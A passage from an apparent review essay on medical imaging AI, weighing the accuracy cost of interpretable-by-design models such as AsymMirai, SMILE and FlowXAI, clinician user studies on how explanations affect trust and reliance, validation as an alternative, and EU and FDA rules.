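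The two bottleneck studies differ in how well the findings determine the answer. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from the same findings that the model predicts, so the bottleneck loses little. In the sheep study, the model had to choose among three levels of pain from eight scores alone. Its kappa was 0.085 lower than that of a network without explanations, a gap of roughly one standard deviation across the five test subsets.

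A bottleneck can also keep its accuracy by using information that its explanation leaves out. Espinosa Zarlenga's leaky bird model might be as accurate as an ordinary network, but much of its accuracy came from information outside the named findings. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raises the same objection to side channels of unnamed features. It proposes distillation, which trains the last step to match an opaque network's outputs as well as the correct labels. This can help that step make better use of the findings, but it can't supply information that they don't contain.

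### AsymMirai and Mirai

Mirai takes four mammograms, two of each breast from different angles. An image network extracts features from each, and a transformer combines them to estimate the risk of cancer over the next one to five years. Donnelly and colleagues replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other. Mirai then consistently predicted a low risk, even for patients with a lesion that needed attention, so it evidently relied on differences between the breasts.

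They built AsymMirai around that observation. It keeps Mirai's image network but replaces the transformer with a direct comparison of left and right. For each angle, the model computes a difference score Δ at every location and keeps the largest:

p = max over locations of Δ

risk score = (p_first angle + p_second angle) / 2

A red box on the mammogram marks the location that supplied each maximum. The box shows a radiologist which area determined the score, but not why the image network detected a difference between the two sides there.

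In the designers' test on 16,314 patients, AsymMirai's AUC was 0.04 to 0.05 lower than Mirai's at every time span. Donnelly and colleagues describe this as similar performance and point out that the confidence intervals overlap. But both models scored the same mammograms, and the differences were significant in a test that accounts for this (P = 0.002 for one year and P < 0.001 for five). For one-year risk, given one patient who developed cancer and one who didn't, AsymMirai ranks them in the wrong order 21% of the time and Mirai 16%. The correlation between the two models' scores is about 0.7, so AsymMirai's scores account for only about half the variation in Mirai's.

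AsymMirai also had an advantage in this test because its developers trained it on other patients from the same hospital system, while Mirai was trained elsewhere. But AsymMirai gives one score for all five time spans, whereas Mirai makes a separate prediction for each.

Ding and colleagues found wider gaps of 0.083 and 0.060. They were promoting a third model, so they had a reason to want both Mirai and AsymMirai to do badly, but no obvious reason to favour Mirai over AsymMirai. Their larger test set included only 18 examinations followed by cancer within a year, so the one-year result (0.694 against 0.801) is imprecise. The second set had only 248 examinations. Even so, this outside test does not support the idea that the designers overstated the loss of accuracy.

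The accuracy gap also varied between groups of patients. For women under 50, Donnelly and colleagues found no significant difference between the models at any time span. Both models performed worse for African American patients than for white patients, with three-year AUCs of 0.63 versus 0.73 for AsymMirai and 0.69 versus 0.77 for Mirai. Making the final step readable did not correct this disparity, which they attribute to the shared image network, whose training data included few African American patients.

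The red box did make some errors visible. In several false alarms, it fell on an asymmetry caused by poor positioning or by an implant that appeared on only one side. Donnelly and colleagues also checked whether the box stayed in nearly the same place from one examination to the next. Among 183 patients for whom it did, the three-year AUC was 0.92. This can't be compared with Mirai's 0.72, which covers all patients. The researchers also identified the useful cut-off from the same data. Most patients in this group showed little change between examinations, and few developed cancer. But if the result holds elsewhere, the explanation could help identify patients for whom the score is especially reliable, which would be useful even if average accuracy were lower.

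### SMILE and FlowXAI

For glaucoma, Yang and colleagues added SMILE's selectors to two existing pairs of image encoders, and agreement with the correct grade rose with both pairs. The dataset had only 100 patients. If the model assigns the three grades about as often as they occur, the first improvement, from 0.654 to 0.692, corresponds to two or three more correct grades per hundred patients. The standard deviations of 0.005 to 0.012 measure variation between repeated runs on this dataset, not how much the result would change with different patients.

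On the other datasets, the methods compared with SMILE differed from it in more than the explanation. SMILE predicted the severity of COVID-19 with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for the best rival and 73.2% for the rival that Yang and colleagues consider closest in design. An increase that large can't safely be credited to the selectors. For Alzheimer's disease, SMILE had the best accuracy (85.1%) but a slightly lower AUC than its closest rival (0.903 against 0.916).

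The results for depression were mixed:

| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SMILE | 67.4% | 0.735 |
| MoNIG | 63.6% | 0.679 |
| MIB | 55.9% | 0.777 |
| MEIB | 52.2% | 0.822 |

Yang and colleagues' comparison of MEIB and SMILE doesn't establish that SMILE is the more accurate model. MEIB classified barely half the patients correctly at the threshold they used, and they argue that its high AUC therefore doesn't lead to usable decisions. But MEIB ranked patients considerably better than SMILE did. With a better threshold, chosen on separate validation patients, it might classify many more patients correctly.

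FlowXAI, which appeared in July 2026, classifies B-cell lymphomas from flow cytometry, a technique that measures markers on individual blood cells. It follows a series of decisions modelled on the priorities of routine diagnosis, whereas the designs above add an explanatory part to an ordinary neural network. Before training, a separate procedure removes samples with an unusual structure. In repeated cross-validation on 19,493 blood samples, FlowXAI performed comparably to a deep-learning system while using about a hundredth as many training samples. Its developers also tested it on samples from another diagnostic centre, which used a different set of antibodies.

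This result fits Rudin's argument about structured data, because each marker has a known meaning. It also suggests that built-in medical knowledge can help with lymphomas too rare to supply thousands of examples, an advantage that AUC comparisons on large datasets miss. FlowXAI did better than the network on cases where FlowXAI's confidence was high, but a fair comparison would also exclude the cases where the network was uncertain. The evaluation used existing samples, and the developers say the system still needs testing in routine use.

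### How far these comparisons can be trusted

Apart from the test by Ding and colleagues, every row of the main table comes from people who designed the explained model. They had more reason to tune their own design carefully than to improve the baseline. Designs that lost a lot of accuracy were probably also less likely to be published.

Wienholt and colleagues published one of the few reports of such failures. They trained two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and PIP-Net, on the same X-rays as MedicalPatchNet. ProtoPNet remained close to chance, and PIP-Net learned to predict only a few of the fourteen labels. These results conflict with Rudin's report that prototype networks roughly match ordinary ones, but they aren't decisive, because Wienholt and colleagues used the default settings of the published software and more tuning might have produced better models. Too little tuning can also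 make an unconstrained network look weak.

Rudin proposes that organisations introducing an opaque model for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would produce more comparisons, including some by people with no stake in the interpretable design. But it could create the opposite bias, because a company selling an opaque model would have little reason to tune the interpretable one.

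Data from other hospitals also matter because an ordinary network may rely on a shortcut, such as the chest drain, that a constrained one can't use. In a paired comparison on the original hospital's images, the difference in AUC will then look like accuracy lost to interpretability, even though the constrained network may be more accurate on patients without a drain. Among the comparisons described here, only those by Ding and colleagues and by FlowXAI's developers included samples from a centre that supplied no training data for the explained model.

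Results so far suggest that building the explanation in often reduces accuracy only slightly when the diagnostic evidence is local or the named findings nearly determine the diagnosis. The loss can be substantial when the model has to combine signs that are far apart or the list of findings is incomplete. AsymMirai's own designers measured a clear loss, so it is not safe to assume there is none.

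### Labels, expertise and pretrained models

A concept bottleneck may match an ordinary network's accuracy and still cost much more to develop. *NEURO-GUARD* (2025) notes that these models typically need dense and expensive labels. The knee dataset contains more than 360,000 recorded findings in addition to the grades. Additive MIL and MedicalPatchNet avoid this expense because they learn from the same labels as their unconstrained counterparts.

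Language models can propose the findings instead, but someone still has to check them. For skin lesions, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* found that automatically generated lists included "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show. *AnyBottle* (2026) avoids hand labelling by training a bottleneck to match an existing opaque model and having an automated agent name the bottleneck's concepts. It recommends that people review those names before using them for important decisions. A bottleneck trained this way may copy the original model's mistakes.

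Choosing a suitable constraint also takes expertise. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical study of image reconstruction in astronomy, accepts that interpretable models can often match opaque ones but argues that the specialist work this requires is itself a trade-off. Rudin agrees that the work can be considerable, but considers it worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, where an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. She admits that many organisations have nobody trained to do it.

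Retraining can take little computing time. Wienholt and colleagues needed about four hours for each model, and Javed and colleagues three to four hours on four graphics processors. Checking the diagnoses again would be a larger task for a hospital that already uses a tested network, because the redesigned network is a different model. Post hoc methods avoid this work.

A model with a built-in explanation can still use a large pretrained model. *Mammo-FM* (2025) describes an image encoder trained on 821,326 mammograms from 140,677 patients, together with radiology reports. Its developers built new versions of Mirai and AsymMirai on this encoder without changing it. For AsymMirai, they trained only the small layers that score the differences between the left and right breasts. The encoder's features remain opaque, so they used a sparse autoencoder and Shapley values to interpret them afterwards.

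MedicalPatchNet works with fewer kinds of encoder. It can apply a pretrained network to each square separately, but a network that processes the whole X-ray at once would mix information between the squares, so the map would no longer reliably show where the evidence was.

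## What explanations do to clinicians' trust and decisions

In most hospitals, a doctor sees the model's output and then makes the diagnosis, so the accuracy of the diagnosis depends on the doctor as well as the model. In *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, Hicks, Storås and colleagues (2024) surveyed 54 medical professionals from eight countries about a network that looks for polyps, growths in the bowel that sometimes turn into cancer. For each of ten images, participants saw the network's prediction with an "intrinsic" and an "extrinsic" heatmap and chose the more helpful one. Overall, they preferred the intrinsic heatmaps.

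This experiment compared two post hoc methods, Grad-CAM and SHAP, both applied to the same finished network. Hicks and colleagues call a method intrinsic if it uses the network's internal workings, so they count Grad-CAM as intrinsic and SHAP as extrinsic. The two heatmaps also looked different, and the participants may simply have preferred one style. Grad-CAM's colours ran from blue to red, while SHAP used pink for evidence in favour of the prediction and blue for evidence against it.

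Two of the ten predictions were confident mistakes, but the participants only had to choose between heatmaps. The experiment therefore can't show whether either heatmap would have helped them notice the mistakes.

A thesis by Orlowska comes closer to the comparison that the polyp study appears to make. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia assessed a Bayesian network, a model made of explicit conditional probabilities, alongside two post hoc methods, one of them based on Shapley values. It too examined the clinicians' perceptions and preferences, not their diagnoses.

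### Trust, accuracy and the rejection of wrong advice

An explanation can improve clinicians' opinion of a tool without improving their diagnoses. It can also improve their diagnoses on average while making clinicians worse at rejecting wrong advice.

Suppose doctors use a tool for a yes-or-no diagnosis and accept 80% of its advice, whether it is right or wrong. An attractive explanation then raises this to 90%. When doctors reject the advice, they give the opposite answer. Out of 100 patients, the number with a correct diagnosis is:

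| Share of advice accepted | Tool right for 80 patients | Tool right for 40 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68 | 44 |
| 90% | 74 | 42 |

With the good tool, the explanation appears to help, because six more patients get a correct diagnosis. But the doctors now reject 10% of the wrong advice instead of 20%, and if the tool starts to fail at a new hospital, the same explanation does harm. An experiment that uses mostly correct advice and reports only average accuracy would miss this.

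### Heatmaps that exposed a biased model

The largest of these experiments included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. After two cases without AI, they saw three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

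Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2 points). A real benefit is possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

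The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An explanation can therefore reveal a model's fault without protecting the patient. Clinicians may have overlooked the highlighted bones or not known how to interpret them.

In the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, by contrast, most students who had trusted the classifier stopped trusting it once they saw that it relied on snow. The students were judging the classifier and saw ten of its predictions together. A clinician diagnosing one patient has a different task and may never see enough heatmaps side by side to notice a pattern.

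Heatmaps also added little in a smaller experiment with an ordinary model. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first unaided, then with a model's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. By the review's assessment, only eight of the studies (15.7%) had a low risk of bias, and one of those eight tested non-experts.

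### Boxes, similar cases and written reasons

Another experiment, with 220 US physicians, compared two forms of explanation for chest X-rays. Some participants saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis, and others saw a typical X-ray of the same disease for comparison. Each physician read eight cases, six with correct advice and two with incorrect advice:

| | Boxes | Typical example |
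|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with incorrect advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |

The boxes improved the physicians' accuracy when the advice was correct. When it was incorrect, the boxes made no significant difference, but the experiment had few such cases. The physicians also aligned with the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. It could explain both the improvement with correct advice and a greater risk from incorrect advice.

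The effect also depended on experience. When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists only if the tool reported low confidence, and other physicians only if it reported high confidence.

The two forms of explanation resemble a post hoc heatmap and a prototype network, but the experiment doesn't show which of those is better for doctors. Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples to imitate an AI tool. Because no model produced these explanations, they can be judged for plausibility but not for faithfulness. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so the very low accuracy with incorrect advice can't be attributed to them.

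Written reasons carry a similar risk. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues had 85 doctors and medical students judge 80 chest X-rays each. The AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 cases with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap added, 20 with a written reason added and 20 with both. The network predicted the finding first and then generated the written reason from that prediction and the image, so the reasons were post hoc.

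Over all cases, accuracy was about the same with the four versions. But when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 6.2 percentage points lower than with heatmaps and 7.3 points lower than with both. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other versions.

Three radiologists had also rated how much correct information each explanation contained, which Kayser and colleagues kept separate from faithfulness. Correct details were harmful when they accompanied a wrong diagnosis. In such cases, participants who saw text explanations were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than those who saw no explanation. A reader who confirms a sentence against the image may take this as support for the diagnosis, although the same shadow on the lung can fit several diseases.

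Text and heatmaps together worked best when a good explanation came with a correct suggestion or a poor explanation came with a wrong one. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. But a doctor in a clinic doesn't know in advance which cases these are, and the gain disappeared in the overall average.

The participants' preferences predicted these results poorly. They ranked text first and heatmaps last, below no explanation at all. On average, they also thought the heatmap version was 17% less accurate than the text version, although the same classifier made all the suggestions.

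Written reasons can improve diagnosis as well as harm it. In a separate study with written cases, a language model's step-by-step reasoning improved physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 12.2% compared with working unaided, and by 7.2% compared with seeing the model's standard answer without an explanation. The benefit probably depends on how often the model is right and on whether readers can judge the reasoning.

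HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes experiments on skin disease, published in August 2026, in which researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia tested heatmaps, similar images and text from a language model as explanations. Non-experts judged whether moles were cancerous, and every kind of explanation made them more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Text raised their confidence even when the AI was wrong, and they often found vague reasons more convincing. Clinicians, who had to list possible diagnoses, were better at resisting wrong advice and did best when they saw the prediction without any explanation.

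### A prototype model in the hands of sonographers

Nearly all these experiments used post hoc explanations or imitations of them. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested an intrinsic explanation. Their prototype network estimates fetal age by comparing parts of an ultrasound image with parts of training images. Nine sonographers and one doctor estimated fetal age from 65 images, first alone, then with the network's estimate, and finally with the matching images and heatmaps as well.

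Nicolson and colleagues define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They measured reliance by how far a clinician moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model's estimate is 220 and the sonographer changes to 213, the weight is 13/20, or 0.65. A weight of 0 means the clinician ignored the model, and 1 means the clinician copied it.

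| | Alone | With the model's estimate | With the explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate clearly helped. Adding the explanation had no significant effect on error, reliance or trust, although it slightly raised the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates. With only ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The stages also came in a fixed order, so practice may have contributed to the small improvement at the end.

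Individual participants varied widely around these averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to become more accurate, and those who didn't tended to become less accurate. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

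A faithful explanation may reduce trust if it doesn't match how clinicians think. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened to some participants, because the network's comparisons differed from their own way of judging age by eye. By the end of the study, the participants were also less comfortable with the idea of using such a tool in their work. Trust ought to fall when a tool's reasons are poor, but these clinicians would have done better by copying the model every time, since its average error on its own was 9.4 days.

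The task was unusual, which limits how far the result applies. Sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of estimating its age by eye, and they may rely on a model differently when doing work they trained for.

### When doctors ignore correct advice

Clinicians lose accuracy when they reject correct AI advice, although over-reliance gets most of the attention. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees from ten countries look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Participants read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction and marks on the scan. Ignoring correct advice did more harm than following incorrect advice. The marks made participants less likely to ignore correct advice and improved their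 accuracy, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed.

*The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. Yesil (2026) reports in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* that the AI gave correct advice in 80% of cases. With correct, marked advice, the odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A reader who gets 80% of scans right unaided would get about 88% right with such advice. Reading time did not fall significantly.

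The figure of 1.84 compares marked advice with no advice, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. It also leaves out the cases in which the advice was wrong. Ignoring correct advice did more harm than following incorrect advice partly because there were 40 correct suggestions and only 10 incorrect ones. A reader who rejects a fifth of the correct suggestions makes eight mistakes, while one who follows half of the incorrect ones makes five. With a less accurate tool, following incorrect advice could do more harm.

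Even so, other work has found the same pattern. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI and heart tracings. Participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The advice raised their average accuracy by only two percentage points, and they ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. After seeing the explanations, Nicolson's clinicians also under-relied on the model about twice as often as they over-relied on it.

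The marks on the brain scans may have worked better than many heatmaps because they pointed to something a doctor could check. A doctor who has missed a small bleed can look at the marked spot and see it. For this purpose, an accurate mark would be just as useful even if the explanation that produced it were unfaithful to the model.

### Trust without faithfulness

Explanations can raise clinicians' trust without improving their diagnoses. In 2024, Chanda and colleagues tested a melanoma tool that explained its diagnoses using the criteria dermatologists apply. Dermatologists were more confident in their own diagnoses and trusted the tool more with these explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

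If this happens with other tools, a developer could gain trust by adding a convincing heatmap instead of reducing wrong diagnoses. This is dangerous because users can't tell whether an explanation is faithful. A plausible heatmap could lead a radiologist to trust the pneumothorax network most with patients who don't have a drain yet, for whom it is least reliable. A tool with no explanation would not give this false reassurance.

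Calling a tool interpretable by design could have the same effect. In the perturbation tests on tissue slides, most attention maps were little better than random rankings, even though they seem trustworthy because they come from inside the model. None of the experiments described here tested whether doctors respond differently to faithful and unfaithful explanations of the same prediction.

Direct comparisons of intrinsic and post hoc explanations are almost as scarce. The polyp study doesn't compare them, and Orlowska's thesis covers ten clinicians' perceptions. The sonographers saw an intrinsic explanation but no post hoc one. A fair test would need two models of similar accuracy, because otherwise doctors might just be responding to the better model. MedicalPatchNet and the ordinary network trained alongside it would work, at least for findings on which they perform equally well. Doctors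 could read X-rays with either model, with and without its heatmap, and researchers could include enough wrong predictions to measure how often the doctors reject them.

### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that neither kind of explanation is the best protection for individual patients. Like Rudin, they point out that a heatmap doesn't show what the network recognised in the highlighted area, and that people tend to assume the network recognised what they would have looked for themselves. They therefore doubt that current methods can justify trust in a single diagnosis, but consider them useful for developing and auditing models. Nicolson and colleagues quote them as calling validation "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated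 with explainability".

Validation here means testing the model on patients it has not seen, both at the original hospital and elsewhere, and checking the results for each patient group separately. Suppose a model is right for 855 of 900 patients under 80 but only 45 of 100 older ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, and only a separate result for the older group shows that it does worse than a coin toss for those patients.

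Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls the general position reliabilism. Its supporters want medical AI to meet the same standard of evidence as other treatments. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown they work. On this view, an opaque model is equally acceptable if its reliability and benefit to patients are well established.

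The user studies give this argument considerable support. Heatmaps did not stop the biased model from misleading clinicians, and text explanations made it harder for them to reject wrong advice. Testing the biased model on patients over 80 could have revealed its fault before any clinician saw its advice.

Grote replies that evidence about a model doesn't transfer to new settings as well as evidence about a drug. A hospital may use different cameras, label its data differently or treat different patients, and any of these can make a network fail. Validation at five hospitals therefore gives limited assurance that a model will work at a sixth. A doctor who doesn't know which features the model uses also has little basis for deciding when to overrule it. Grote concludes that interpretability by design is the most promising answer, particularly in models that combine deep learning with readable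 components, such as the mammography model with prototypes for mass margins. He doesn't think the simplest interpretable models will be feasible for many clinical tasks, and he accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new settings.

Explanations can also help validators decide what to test. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large collection of patient data. One of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. Tests on other patients at the same hospital would probably not have exposed the model's reliance on these visits, because priests would have visited dying patients there too. A test at a hospital with different customs might have shown a drop in accuracy, but not the cause. Knowing the cause lets developers remove the variable or check how the model behaves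 without it.

This reply is a stronger defence of explanations for developers than of explanations for doctors at the bedside. One person with time to examine the model can find the priest's visit, but individual heatmaps protect patients only if every doctor notices the problem in every affected case. Some evidence supports developers' use of explanations, while doctors' use of heatmaps did poorly in the trial with the biased model.

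Validation results can also help doctors with individual patients if they are presented suitably. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) describes an experiment in which 272 participants received different kinds of information about an AI's performance. Participants made better decisions when they were told how well the AI had done on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when it was confident but wrong. They did not report understanding the system better, and learning its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. A hospital could provide information about similar cases for an opaque model if it has enough comparable cases and a sensible way of deciding which ones are similar.

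Interviews suggest that clinicians might welcome such practical help. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted guidance on how to act on a tool's output more than technical transparency, while the experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures more. It may also help to have doctors record a first diagnosis before the tool shows its answer, because people in the skin disease experiments relied more on the AI when they saw an explanation before forming their own view.

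### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include much diagnostic software, to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It does not require developers to choose between intrinsic and post hoc explanations. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known risks. People overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

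A heatmap could help a developer meet these duties, but so could clear information about when the model fails. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) points out that, under the Act, users need to understand how reliable a tool is and how likely it is to be biased. It tested ways of presenting this information in three experiments with an invented disease and an invented AI, and found that warning people about the risk of AI error reduced how much they picked up the AI's bias. The task deliberately excluded medical knowledge, so whether such warnings work equally well on trained doctors is still untested.

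Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also has no general rule favouring either kind of explanation. In non-binding guiding principles on transparency issued in 2024, the FDA and the British and Canadian regulators encourage developers to tell users about a model's performance, its limitations and, where possible, the logic behind its results.

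Explanations have a more direct legal effect on some software that works with patient records. US law exempts some decision-support programs from regulation as medical devices if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify, however good their explanations are, so the developer of an X-ray or tissue-slide model still has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective.
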